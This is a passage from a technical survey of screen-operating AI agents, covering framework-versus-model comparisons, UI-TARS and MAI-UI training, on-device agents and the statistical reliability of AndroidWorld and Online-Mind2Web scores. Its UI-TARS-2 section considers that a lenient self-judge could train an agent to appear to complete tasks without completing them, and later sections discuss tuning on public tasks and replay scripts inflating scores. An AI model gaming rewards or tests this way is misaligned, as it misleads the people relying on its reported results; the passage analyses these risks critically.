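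The six-agent test couldn't show whether Operator won because of its model or because of the software around it. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, October 2025) described a project that runs the same models inside different frameworks and records the cost. For Online-Mind2Web, the project used SeeAct and Browser Use. Three of the models are shown below. The scores and total costs are from the leaderboard's *Online Mind2Web* page, and the other figures are calculated from them.

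| Backbone | Framework | Score | Total cost | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | SeeAct | 42.3% | $171 | $0.57 | $1.35 |
| GPT-5 | Browser-Use | 32.0% | $736 | $2.45 | $7.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SeeAct | 36.7% | $246 | $0.82 | $2.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Browser-Use | 40.0% | $1,577 | $5.26 | $13.14 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | SeeAct | 26.7% | $5 | $0.02 | $0.06 |
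| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Browser-Use | 29.0% | $9 | $0.03 | $0.10 |

The two best results, SeeAct with GPT-5 and Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4, differ by seven tasks out of 300, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But each solved task cost almost ten times as much with Browser-Use and Claude Sonnet 4.

The dollar figures have not yet been corrected for a known error. On 5 October 2026, the leaderboard's maintainers reported that their software had counted some model responses twice. This exactly doubled the reported cost of some runs and left others unaffected, so the true ratio between those two pairs could be about 5, 10 or 20. Comparisons within one model are probably safer, since the error seems to depend on how the software logged each model. With GPT-5, Browser-Use cost about four times as much as SeeAct, and with Claude about six times as much. None of the figures include the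 discounts companies give for repeated input.

Neither framework is simply better. With GPT-5, SeeAct solved 31 more tasks than Browser-Use, but with Claude Sonnet 4 it solved ten fewer. Across the ten model settings that ran in both frameworks, the gap ranged from 2 to 13 points and averaged about 8. That is large enough to reverse many rankings of models, so a score that names only the model is incomplete. (Each combination ran only once, and differences of two or three points mean little.)

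Changing the backbone model can matter even more. The framework in *Avenir-Web* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) scored 53.7% with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 25.7% with the small open model Qwen-3-VL-8B. Before each task, the agent looks up guides to the website and writes a short plan. It might learn, for example, that the careers link is at the bottom of the page. In a test on 50 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, removing this step lowered the number solved from 24 to 18. The difference could be due to chance, but it fits AppAgent's results, in which knowing an app in advance helped. Looking up guides also resembles the outside help that Xue and colleagues tried to exclude by banning Google.

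### Scores of 97% in 2026

The best results of 2026 are far above anything in the 2025 test.

| Agent | Score | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Hark Handoff | 97.7% | People, for the official leaderboard |
| Yutori Navigator n1.5 | 97.3% | People, for the official leaderboard |
| Browser Use Cloud | 97% | Browser Use's own model-based judge |
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | OpenAI, which did not publish its judge |
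| MolmoWeb 2, 27B | 75.3% | GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model |
| Avenir-Web with Gemini 3 Pro | 53.7% | WebJudge |

The top two results deserve the most weight because people judged them. *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* lists both. It comes from Careerflow, a company that now does the official human evaluation, assigning several reviewers to each task and checking uncertain cases again. Hark Handoff leads Navigator by a single task. On hard tasks, the two scored 100% and 96%, compared with about 43% for Operator earlier.

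Careerflow has a conflict of interest, because the agent's maker pays it $3,500 to judge a full set of runs. Its verdicts may still be correct, and companies pay their auditors too. But Careerflow also advertises that one customer, Blink, reports a perfect score, which is surprising on live websites. Müller attributes Browser Use's few remaining failures to unavailable sites, ambiguous instructions and pages that had changed since the benchmark was created. Somebody must have repaired such tasks or judged them leniently for Blink to get a perfect score.

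Browser Use's own 97% is weaker evidence. The company let Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, repeatedly redesign the web agent and test it. The biggest gain came from allowing the agent to write Python to extract data from pages. Müller argues that a judge working from screenshots would treat data gathered this way as invented, so the company built a judge that can investigate and adjusted its verdicts to match people's. The argument is reasonable, but the company is still scoring its own product with its own judge. It also scored itself in 2024, using WebVoyager's judge. Unlike OpenAI, it published the runs and verdicts, so others can check them.

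Müller also admits that automatic redesign tends to produce tricks that help with only one task, and describes rejecting many by hand. The 300 tasks have been public since 2025. Their designers, OSU NLP, ask developers not to train on them, but no one can enforce that. An agent that scores 97% on these tasks might do worse on 300 new ones of the same kind.

The lower scores are just as hard to compare. Le Fil IA's *MolmoWeb 2* (2026) reports on a family of open web agents released on 2 December 2026. The largest model scored 75.3%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.8% under the same judge. An agent built on that same Claude model scores 90.5% on Steel.dev's list and 86% on Müller's. Another agent, TinyFish, scores 90% on one list and 81% on the other. So two published scores can differ by ten points or more without any difference in ability.

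The 2025 finding that even the best web agent failed about four in ten of these tasks is out of date. Human judges have now passed nearly every run by at least two agents, and the problems with judging are too small to explain the rise from 61% to 97%. The 2025 warning about self-reported scores holds up much better. Scores on Online-Mind2Web are also becoming too high to distinguish the best agents, as happened with WebVoyager. According to Le Fil IA, the largest MolmoWeb 2 model scores 94.2% on WebVoyager but fully completes only 46.0% of the tasks in Odysseys, a newer benchmark with more complex browsing tasks.

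## 2025 and 2026: models trained to operate screens themselves

The designers of AppAgent, Mobile-Agent and SeeAct built their agents around a model someone else had trained. They could change the prompts, tools and memory, but they couldn't correct GPT-4V when it misread a screen. In January 2025, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University released UI-TARS, a model that takes in screenshots and outputs the next tap, with no ranker or separate pointing model. Qin, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *UI-TARS*, argue that hand-written frameworks break when apps and tasks change, and that the experience an agent gains in them rarely improves the underlying model.

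By the end of 2025, a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained to operate screens could use a phone better than a general-purpose model with 235 billion. But adding a separate check on each action still helps some of these trained models a great deal.

### A thought and an action

At each step UI-TARS writes a short thought and then an action. Qin and colleagues express this as a probability, shown here with the five earlier screenshots they kept in their tests:

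*P*(*t*ₙ, *a*ₙ | *I*, *t*₁, *a*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁, *a*ₙ₋₁, *o*ₙ₋₅, …, *o*ₙ)

Here *I* is the user's instruction, *o* is a screenshot, *t* is a thought and *a* is an action. The model receives all its earlier thoughts and actions as text but only the most recent screenshots, so the thoughts also serve as working memory, much like AppAgent's running summary.

The actions available on every device include Click(x, y), Drag, Scroll, Type and Wait. On phones, the model can also long-press and use the back, home and enter buttons. It calls Finished() to end the task and CallUser() to request that the user take over, for instance at a login page. Coordinates are relative to screen size, so the model can use the same format on a small phone and a large monitor.

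Qin and colleagues started from Alibaba's open model Qwen2-VL, in versions with 2, 7 and 72 billion parameters, and trained it on about 50 billion tokens. Open datasets alone supplied 18.4 million labeled screen elements for teaching the model where to point, but only about 151,000 recordings of whole tasks. Nearly all of these recordings came from phones and none from desktop computers, so the team recorded more on PCs. They also trained the model to describe elements and explain what had changed between two screenshots, and added 6 million illustrated tutorials from the web.

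The recordings also didn't show why people tapped what they did. Qin and colleagues first gave a model each recorded action and had it write a thought leading up to it. Because the model was given the action, a thought produced this way can be a rationalisation. So they also had an early version of UI-TARS generate several thoughts and actions without being given the recorded action, and kept a thought that led to the right one.

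Thinking before acting made the 7-billion-parameter version slightly worse on three offline benchmarks that resembled the training data, when it gave one answer per step. It helped considerably on AndroidWorld, for which the model had no training data.

The largest UI-TARS model got 68.6%, 63.5% and 62.1% of steps right on Multimodal-Mind2Web's three test sets. SeeAct had scored about the same when a person selected the page elements it described. But UI-TARS was trained on recordings from Mind2Web, and SeeAct's test on live websites had already shown that offline scores can be a poor predictor of live success for a model trained that way.

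### Learning from a wrong click

People who record demonstrations try not to make mistakes, so a model that only imitates them never learns how to recover from one. Qin and colleagues ran UI-TARS on hundreds of virtual computers, collected its mistakes, and had annotators write two corrections for each. Suppose the model should have bookmarked a web page but clicked the button that closes it. The first correction replaces that click with a click on the bookmark button. The second keeps the mistake and shows the model reopening the page to try again.

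Ordinary training on these corrections teaches the model what to do, but makes no use of the bad click. Qin and colleagues therefore added direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on both actions at once. For a situation *s*, a mistaken action *a* and a corrected action *a*′, the model minimises

−log σ( β log [π(*a*′|*s*) / π₀(*a*′|*s*)] − β log [π(*a*|*s*) / π₀(*a*|*s*)] )

π is the probability the model now gives an action, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to a change. The loss falls when the bookmark button becomes more likely relative to the close button.

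With a limit of 15 steps, DPO raised the 72-billion-parameter model's score on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, from 18.8% to 22.7%. The 7-billion version gained only one point. On AndroidWorld, Qin and colleagues tested the models without DPO. The 72-billion version completed 46.6% of tasks and the 7-billion version 33.0%, while the best framework built on GPT-4o completed 44.8%. According to the paper's abstract, UI-TARS outperforms such frameworks, but the larger model's lead on AndroidWorld was about two tasks out of 116.

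### Practising whole tasks

Correcting individual steps requires someone to find the wrong ones. In reinforcement learning, the model instead attempts a whole task, receives a reward that depends on the outcome, and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. ByteDance made this central to UI-TARS-2, described in *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025).

The company also collected better thoughts by having annotators install a recording tool on their own computers and say aloud what they were thinking as they worked. An earlier attempt to add the reasoning afterwards had failed because people couldn't reconstruct it. Other annotators watched the model work and either accepted its proposed action or substituted a better one. The best runs went into the next round of supervised training, and weaker ones went into an earlier, broader stage of training.

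Here is how a short episode of reinforcement learning might go. The phone is open to a chat with Maria, and the model has to tell her that the user is running ten minutes late. The actions use UI-TARS's format, but the thoughts and coordinates are invented, and the example includes one deliberate mistake.

| Screenshot | Thought | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Maria's chat, with an empty text box | I need to tap the text box. | Click(0.07, 0.94) |
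| Attachment menu | I hit the "+" by mistake. I should close this menu. | PressBack() |
| Maria's chat | The text box is to the right of the "+". | Click(0.45, 0.94) |
| Chat with the keyboard open | I can type the message now. | Type("I'm running ten minutes late") |
| Message in the text box | It hasn't been sent yet. | Click(0.93, 0.58) |
| Message in the conversation | The message has been sent. | Finished() |

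The episode earns a reward of 1. If the model had declared the task finished one action earlier, with the message still in the text box, it would have earned 0.

To assign rewards, ByteDance used scripts to read the score in games, and a language model to compare answers with a reference where one existed. Many ordinary web tasks had neither a score nor a reference answer, so UI-TARS-2 judged its own runs from the text history and the last five screenshots. On 300 human-labeled runs, its verdicts had an F1 score of 83.8 out of 100. F1 combines the share of real successes that the judge finds with the share of its "success" verdicts that are right. UI-TARS-2 marked failed runs as successes relatively often.

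A lenient judge could teach the model to appear to complete tasks without completing them. ByteDance inspected the rewards by hand and found no substantial sign of this. It says the flawed judge still worked because a failed run usually contains many correct steps, which deserve some credit. Scores also rose on AndroidWorld, which is stronger evidence because code checks the outcome there.

The reward then has to change the model. UI-TARS-2 uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which maximises the average over all tokens of

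min( *r* *Â*, clip(*r*, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) *Â* )

For each token the model wrote, *r* is its new probability divided by its old one. The advantage, *Â*, measures how much better the run went than a separate value model predicted. If the value model predicted a 60% chance of success and Maria got her message, the advantage would be roughly +0.4, and training would make the tokens in that run more likely. The clip function limits how much one lucky run can change the model. With ε_high at 0.3, raising a token's probability from 0.10 brings no further benefit once it passes 0.13.

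In a successful run, the accidental tap on the "+" can also get some credit. Over many attempts this credit should average out, because runs with stray taps fail more often. The value model can also help by lowering its prediction when the attachment menu opens.

Reinforcement learning raised UI-TARS-2's AndroidWorld score from 64.6% to 73.3%, a gain of about ten tasks, although most of the practice tasks were in web browsers. Its OSWorld score rose from 43.0% to 47.5%. During training, the model's reasoning became shorter, and it needed fewer steps for general web tasks.

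About two thirds of the improvement over the first UI-TARS came before this final round of reinforcement learning. (The first model's AndroidWorld score is 46.6% in its own paper and 44.6% in the later report.) UI-TARS-2 has a much newer backbone, with 230 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time. Some of the earlier improvement may also come from reinforcement learning, since the supervised training data for UI-TARS-2 included runs by versions already trained that way.

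### How much size matters

Alibaba trained a similar family of phone agents in four sizes, starting from its Qwen3-VL models. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAI-UI Technical Report*, describe how the models practised on as many as 512 Android emulators at once. Instead of a value model, they used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares 16 attempts at the same task:

*Â* = (*R* − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

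If four of the 16 attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If every attempt fails, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from them. Zhou and colleagues therefore matched task difficulty to the model's current ability and added stored successes to groups that had none. They also penalised repeated sequences of actions, because agents tend to get stuck in loops.

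MAI-UI shows that GRPO can produce a strong agent, although PPO clearly outperformed it in ByteDance's earlier trials. The MAI-UI agent's success rate rose by 4.3 points when Zhou and colleagues let each practice run last up to 50 steps instead of 15, and by 5.2 points when they increased the number of emulators from 32 to 512.

The table shows AndroidWorld success rates before and after the whole training programme, which also included supervised training.

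| Parameters | Qwen3-VL | MAI-UI | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 36.4% | 49.1% | 12.7 |
| 8 billion | 47.6% | 70.7% | 23.1 |
| 32 billion | 57.3% | 73.3% | 16.0 |
| 235 billion | 63.7% | 76.7% | 13.0 |

On AndroidWorld, increasing model size from 2 to 8 billion parameters added about 25 completed tasks, while a further increase to 235 billion added only seven, even though the two largest models had also received extra training data.

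Increasing model size helps more on harder tasks. The three larger models completed 27.5%, 36.2% and 39.7% of the screen-only tasks in MobileWorld, a benchmark Alibaba designed to be closer to everyday use.

### Mobile-Agent gets its own model

The Mobile-Agent line also moved to specially trained models. Mobile-Agent-v3, from 2025, is a framework built around GUI-Owl, Alibaba's model for operating screens. Mobile-Agent-v3.5 followed in 2026 with GUI-Owl-1.5.

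GUI-Owl can also work without the framework. In *AndroidReality*, Liu, Da and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models from the GUI-Owl and UI-TARS families, giving each the latest screenshot and its action history. Under normal conditions, the 4-billion-parameter version of GUI-Owl-1.5 completed 43.1% of AndroidWorld's tasks. Zhou and colleagues list the older GUI-Owl-7B at 66.4%, not far below MAI-UI-8B.

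On MobileWorld's screen-only tasks, however, GUI-Owl-7B completed just 7.7%, and the 32-billion-parameter version did little better at 8.5%. A trained model can evidently do well on one set of phone tasks and fail nearly all of another. MAI-UI-8B did much better, but part of its lead may come from familiarity with the apps. It had practiced on the workplace chat app Mattermost, the social network Mastodon and the shopping app Mall4Uni, all of which MobileWorld uses.

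### Running the agent on the phone

A small model could run on the phone itself, which would keep screenshots private and work without a connection. In 2026 this was still slow and unreliable. *Building Fully On-Device GUI Agents with Mobile NPUs* (Dong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested several agents on a Xiaomi 17, using its neural processing unit (NPU), a chip designed to run neural networks. In the AndroidWorld tests, the agents ran entirely on the phone, while the apps they controlled ran in an emulator on a PC. The task counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

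| Agent | Input | Easy tasks | Medium and hard tasks | Completed, of 116 | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-UI-2B | Screenshot | 8.2% | 0% | 5 | 13.3 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | Screenshot | 16.3% | 3.6% | 12 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Screenshot | 14.8% | 7.3% | 13 | 16.1 |
| T3A+ with Qwen3-4B | UI tree | 13.1% | 5.5% | 11 | 34.8 |
| DroidPrefill with Qwen3-4B | UI tree | 37.7% | 7.3% | 27 | 5.2 |

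MAI-UI-2B completed about 57 tasks in Alibaba's own test but five on the phone. GUI-Owl-1.5-4B completed 50 in Liu and colleagues' test but 12 on the phone. To make the models fit and run at a tolerable speed, Dong and colleagues used weights compressed to 4 bits and shrank each screenshot from 1,080 × 2,400 pixels to 512 × 512. At or near full resolution, processing one screenshot took more than 80 seconds. They didn't measure how much each change hurt performance, but the shrinking must have made small targets hard to locate.

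Compressing a model that runs on a server can make it faster with only a modest loss of accuracy. When ByteDance compressed UI-TARS-2's weights to 4 bits, the time per step fell from 4.0 to 2.5 seconds and the OSWorld score fell from 47.5% to 44.4%.

DroidPrefill, Dong and colleagues' own system, uses no screenshots and avoids most of the text a model would otherwise write. In one of their measurements, the phone's NPU could read 1,473 tokens a second but write only 17.9. DroidPrefill therefore turns the UI tree into a lettered menu of possible actions, such as "A. Tap [Add alarm]" and "B. Press Back", and checks which letter the model assigns the highest probability of coming next. If that letter is far enough ahead of the others and the action is of a type that the model usually gets right, the phone performs it at once. Otherwise the model writes a brief note on what remains to be done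 and what the screen shows, then chooses.

T3A+ used the same language model but had it write out its reasoning and action at every step. It took almost seven times as long and completed fewer than half as many tasks. In a separate test on the easy tasks, Dong and colleagues replaced DroidPrefill's brief notes with unrestricted reasoning, and the success rate fell from 37.7% to 21.3%. A small model with limited room for reasoning seems to do better when the program narrows its choices.

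Even so, DroidPrefill failed more than three quarters of the tasks. Dong and colleagues left measurements of energy use and heat to future work, so its effect on the battery is unknown. Its immediate decisions save time but may not save energy, because the model may keep computing in the background to check them.

MAI-UI proposes a compromise in which a small model on the phone carries out the task and regularly checks whether it has gone wrong. If it has, and the context contains nothing private, it sends a summary of the error to a large model in the cloud, which takes over. Zhou and colleagues report that this improved performance by 33% over the phone model alone and cut calls to the cloud model by more than 40%.

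### Whether a trained model still needs a framework

Qin and colleagues' argument against frameworks has held up for planning and pointing. UI-TARS does both in one output, so no separate pointing model has to interpret a planner's vague description. UI-TARS-2 keeps recent steps in full and condenses older ones, which is similar to Mobile-Agent-v2's progress summary.

Direct comparisons with frameworks are less favourable to these models. Zhou and colleagues left frameworks out of their AndroidWorld table to isolate what the models could do alone, but included them for MobileWorld. There, frameworks that paired a leading general model with a small pointing model completed 47.8% of the screen-only tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 54.0% with GPT-5 and 55.6% with Gemini 3 Pro, while the largest MAI-UI completed 39.7%. The general models may have been better planners, so this doesn't show that the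 framework itself helped.

Nor did the general models stay ahead. In July 2026, *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* gave MAI-UI's successor a score of 82.1% on MobileWorld, compared with 70.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 67.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. Its designers had trained it on runs of more than 100 steps and added over 100 physical phones, because models that did well in simulators often failed on real devices. (These scores may cover a different selection of tasks from the 2025 ones, and Alibaba designed both the benchmark and the winning model.)

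A fairer test of a framework keeps the trained model and adds a single role. Guo and colleagues did this by giving GUI-Owl-1.5-8B a reflector to judge its actions. The agent completed many more tasks, and most of the gain remained when GUI-Owl itself acted as the reflector in a separate call. The model could evidently detect many of its mistakes when prompted to check for them, but often missed them while choosing the next action.

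This is strong evidence that training had not yet made frameworks unnecessary for small models, though the same may not be true of the largest ones. Guo and colleagues tested their reflector with two 8-billion-parameter models, and in Wu and colleagues' web experiment, splitting the work into roles helped Gemini 2.5 Pro much less than it helped GPT-4o. Training might also build reflection into the model, as it did with planning and pointing. UI-TARS-2 already learned to judge whole runs to supply its own rewards, but noticing a bad tap in time to undo it is a different skill.

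The Mobile-Agent team also uses its framework to gather training data. Qwen-UI-Agent keeps some software around the model to track tasks that move between a phone and a computer and to suggest tasks in response to notifications, but neither job requires multiple agents to discuss each action.

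## AndroidWorld scores from 2024 to 2026

AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 tasks in 20 Android apps, became the usual way to compare phone agents. The best published score rose from 30.6% in May 2024 to 97.4% in October 2025. People tested by the benchmark's designers scored 80.0%. The rise in agents' scores is too large to be chance, but most claims based on AndroidWorld concern much smaller differences, often of three or four tasks.

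### One text message, from instruction to check

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that software can score by inspecting the phone. Most tasks are templates whose blanks the program fills in at random, so the 116 tasks can appear in millions of versions. One task is to send a text in the app Simple SMS Messenger. The number and message below are invented.

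| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Instruction | The program picks a number and a message, and tells the agent to send "I'm running ten minutes late" to 555-0142. |
| Reset | It deletes every text message on the emulated phone and sets the clock to 15:34 UTC on 15 October 2023. |
| Run | The agent has up to 12 steps to open the app, enter the number, type the message and send it. |
| Check | The program searches the phone's message database for that text and that number. |
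| Cleanup | It deletes the messages again. |

The check doesn't depend on whether the last screenshot looks right. In the published outline of the code, the program only looks for a matching message, so an agent that sent the message twice would wrongly pass.

For other tasks, the program checks for a file, a calendar entry or a system setting. When the phone's internal state is hard to reach, as with a stopwatch, it checks the on-screen elements instead. Some tasks are questions, such as when the next meeting with someone is, and the program compares the agent's answer with the correct one. A few two-part tasks give half credit for completing one part. The step limit is usually about twice the number of steps a person needed and ranges from 10 to 120.

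Rawles and colleagues fixed the phone model, the Android version and the version of every app, and chose apps that need no login. This makes the test repeatable, but also more controlled than everyday phone use. The 116 tasks are unevenly spread across apps, with four apps (calendar, settings, notes and recipes) accounting for 59 of them.

The human score comes from two software engineers who had one attempt at each task. They lost points mostly by misreading the instruction or making small slips, such as typing the wrong file extension, and sometimes because they didn't know the app. So 80.0% is how well a competent person does on a first try, and an agent that beats it isn't necessarily better than a phone's owner at using it.

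### M3A and the effect of luck

Rawles and colleagues also built a baseline agent, M3A, which calls the model twice per step. In the first call, the model receives the instruction, a list of elements from the UI tree and a screenshot with numbered boxes, then writes a reason and an action. In the second, a reflection step, it writes a short note on whether the action worked and what to try next. These notes become the agent's history. A text-only version uses the UI tree without screenshots.

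With GPT-4 Turbo as the backbone, the text-only version scored 30.6% and the version with screenshots 25.4%. A simplified text-only version, without the second call or the guidelines on operating a phone, scored 19.8%. SeeAct, adapted to Android, scored 15.5%. It had difficulty with long presses and swipes, and because its history recorded its actions but not their results, it sometimes scrolled until it ran out of steps.

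The 30.6% came from a single run with one random seed, the number that determines how the program fills in the blanks in each task. When Rawles and colleagues ran the text-only version with three seeds, it scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%. The six-task difference between M3A with and without screenshots is smaller than the gap between the best and worst of these runs, so it is weak evidence about whether screenshots help.

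The seed can change how hard a task is. In the expense app, categories such as "Housing" are visible at once, but "Food" appears only after scrolling sideways, which M3A never discovered. Rawles and colleagues ran five tasks 20 times each. M3A never added an expense or edited a note with one fixed seed, but it often succeeded at both tasks when the seed varied.

### From 30.6% to 97.4%

The table gives the main scores, all reported by the developers themselves. "Both" means the agent received a screenshot and the UI tree.

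| Date | System | Backbone | Input | Type | Score | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | M3A | GPT-4 Turbo | UI tree | Framework | 30.6% | 1 |
| January 2025 | SeeAct-V with UGround | GPT-4o | Screenshot | Framework | 44.0% | 1 |
| January 2025 | UI-TARS | UI-TARS-72B | Screenshot | Single model | 46.6% | 1 |
| April 2025 | Agent S2 | Not specified | Screenshot | Framework | 54.3% | 1 |
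| August 2025 | GUI-Owl | GUI-Owl-7B | Screenshot | Single model | 66.4% | 1 |
| August 2025 | Mobile-Agent-v3 | GUI-Owl-32B | Screenshot | Framework | 73.3% | 1 |
| August 2025 | FinalRun | GPT-5 | Both | Framework | 76.7% | 1 |
| September 2025 | AutoGLM-Mobile | Its own 9B model | Both | Single model | 80.2% | 1 |
| October 2025 | Surfer 2 | o3 and Holo1.5-72B | Screenshot | Framework | 87.1% | 1 |
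| October 2025 | DroidRun | GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Both | Framework | 91.4% | 1 |
| October 2025 | AGI-0 | Not specified | Screenshot | Framework | 97.4% | 1 |
| September 2026 | H Company's agent | Holo4-35B-A3B | Not specified | Framework | 77.6% | Mean of 2 to 4 |
| September 2026 | H Company's agent | Holo4-27B | Not specified | Framework | 85.1% | Mean of 2 to 4 |

AutoGLM-Mobile reached the human score in September 2025 with only 9 billion parameters. A month later, three frameworks were well above it.

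The 2026 entries are lower because they come from a different kind of effort. On 28 September, *Holo4* (Theillard, 2026) announced the two newest models from H Company, which also makes Surfer 2. The company released the weights of both new models, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Their scores and their cost of 7 or 8 cents per task are from LLM Reference's *AndroidWorld*, a page that collects developers' results. For a company choosing a phone agent, 85.1% at that price may be more useful than 97.4% from a closed system.

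### How many tasks make a difference

Each task is worth 1/116 of the total, or 0.86 percentage points. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 116) ≈ 0.073

or about 7 points in either direction. AutoGLM-Mobile's 80.2% is therefore compatible with anything from about 73% to 87%, and one run can't show whether it is better than a person.

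This formula is unreliable near the top of the scale, and would give an agent that completed all 116 tasks a margin of zero. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) recommends the Wilson interval, which avoids this problem. The Wilson interval is 96.8% to 100% for a perfect score, 92.7% to 99.1% for AGI-0 and 84.9% to 95.3% for DroidRun.

The difference between two agents' scores carries the uncertainty of both. Mobile-Agent-v3 scored 73.3% (85 tasks), and the largest MAI-UI model scored 76.7% (89 tasks). If each score came from its own random sample of tasks, a gap at this level would have to be about 11 points, or 13 tasks, to be distinguishable from chance.

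However, both agents attempted the same 116 tasks, so comparing them task by task can be more sensitive. This comparison uses only the tasks that one agent solved and the other failed. In the best case for the leader, it solved every task the other did plus four more. If the agents were equally good, each of those four tasks would be equally likely to favor either agent, and the probability that all four favored the same one would be 2 × (½)⁴ = 12.5%. A four-task gap between two single runs is therefore never strong evidence. A six-task gap would be strong evidence if the leader also solved every task the other did, because the probability would then be 3.1%.

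This test needs each agent's result on each task, which most developers don't include in their papers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AndroidWorld* collects such results for AutoDevice (94.8%), DroidRun and FinalRun. AutoDevice leads DroidRun by four tasks, so their order is uncertain.

Small gaps between scores can easily mislead. In June 2026, H Company's *Holo3.1* reported 79.3% for its 35B-A3B model. Three months later, the Holo4 model of the same size scored 77.6%, a difference of two tasks.

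All of these margins are calculated as if the tasks were independent, but D'Oro and colleagues object that they aren't. An agent that can't operate the calendar's date picker will fail several of the 17 calendar tasks, so AndroidWorld's 116 tasks provide less evidence than 116 independent tasks would. They propose averaging within each app first and then across apps, and estimating the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the tasks within each app. But on AndroidWorld, this averaging would give the drawing app's only task as much weight as all 17 calendar tasks combined.

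The 7-point margin is too wide for measuring how much an agent's score varies when it repeats the same tasks. An agent that always solves 80 of the tasks, never solves 10 and has an even chance on each of the other 26 would average 80.2%, and its score would mostly stay within about 4 points of that. Averaging several runs, as H Company did, reduces this variation but doesn't show how the agent would do on other tasks.

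### Practising for a public test

Developers can train on AndroidWorld's tasks, or adjust an agent until it passes them, because the tasks are public. V-Droid, a framework with an 8-billion-parameter model, scored 59.5% in March 2025 after training on AndroidWorld's own apps and tasks. UI-TARS scored 46.6% without any training data from the benchmark, so the two scores measure different things. AppAgentX's 62.5% may also partly reflect practice, because the agent ran the tasks twice.

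Repeated tuning is harder to detect. DroidRun's developers reported 63.0%, then 78.4% on 19 September 2025 and 91.4% on 6 October. The first jump came with a switch to GPT-5 for reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Pro for acting. Some of the total gain of 33 tasks surely reflects a better agent. But tuning on known tasks also produces tricks that work nowhere else, as Browser Use found on Online-Mind2Web, and the final score doesn't show how much of the gain came from such tricks.

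The random blanks should prevent the crudest form of practice, memorising the taps. D'Oro and colleagues tested this memorisation on benchmarks where each task always starts the same way. They recorded a leading model's successful runs and wrote a one-megabyte script that replayed the actions without any input from the screen.

| Benchmark | Model | Blind replay |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 70.6% | 71.1% |
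| MobileWorld | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld, with varied content and appearance | 45.7% | 6.9% |

They didn't run the script on AndroidWorld, which they rate as only partly varied because it doesn't independently change things like the apps' appearance. AndroidWorld's protection against replayed taps also depends on how developers use it. Rawles and colleagues fixed the seed for their main result and, according to LLM Reference, Google DeepMind did the same when it measured 69.7% for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A fixed seed makes a result easier to reproduce, but it also gives every run the same names, numbers and files, so replayed taps would probably work on many tasks. There's no sign that any agent in the table replayed taps. Averaging over several new seeds would rule this out and give a better estimate.

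Replay also explains what is wrong with scores that allow several attempts. Pass@*k* is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in *k* tries. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* each time, independently, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Pass@*k* counts a task as solved if any of *k* tries succeeds, so an agent that completes a text-message task 60% of the time reaches 94% with three tries. D'Oro and colleagues prove that, on a test that never changes, pass@*k* equals the expected score of a script that replays one success per task. It is also a poor guide to everyday use, because a failed try may already have texted the wrong person. Surfer 2 scored 87.1% on its first try and 93.1% within three. The OSCAR paper reports only a four-try score, 61.6%, which can't be compared with the single-run scores in the table.

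Sometimes the recorded runs don't support the score. In August 2025, the developers of the agent mobile-use had marked some runs as successful even though they contained wrong actions. In one of these, the agent had to paste the clipboard into a note, and the developers corrected the label after others noticed the error. Others could notice it only because the recordings had been published, as H Company did for Holo4.

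Copying scores from earlier papers can also bring old test conditions into a comparison. *SE-GA* takes the results of UI-TARS, UGround and several others from the UI-TARS paper, on the grounds that some of the original training data and infrastructure can't be reproduced. That is reasonable, but the copied scores still depend on the seeds, step limits and model versions the original teams used.

### Framework or backbone?

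Mobile-Agent-v3 scored 6.9 points more than GUI-Owl-7B alone, but it ran on the larger GUI-Owl-32B, so both the framework and the model differed. In the results Zhou and colleagues published, going from 8 to 32 billion parameters added 2.6 points for MAI-UI and 9.7 points for the Qwen3-VL models it started from. The larger model could therefore account for the whole difference. Isolating the framework's effect would require running GUI-Owl-32B both alone and inside Mobile-Agent-v3, with the same seeds.

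The best evidence that the backbone matters comes from Rawles and colleagues, who ran the text-only M3A on three models. It scored 9.5% with Google's open model Gemma 2, 19.4% with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 30.6% with GPT-4 Turbo. Agents built on GPT-4o point the same way. Between December 2024 and June 2025, five teams that used it reported scores from 42.2% to 47.4%, a range of six tasks, despite quite different designs. (A sixth got 34.5%.)

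There is also some evidence that the framework affects the score. FinalRun and DroidRun both gave GPT-5 a screenshot and the UI tree, yet DroidRun completed 17 more tasks, which is too many to be chance. But DroidRun also used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a second model, and its developers tuned it over several rounds, so its architecture may explain only part of the difference.

### What AndroidWorld can still distinguish

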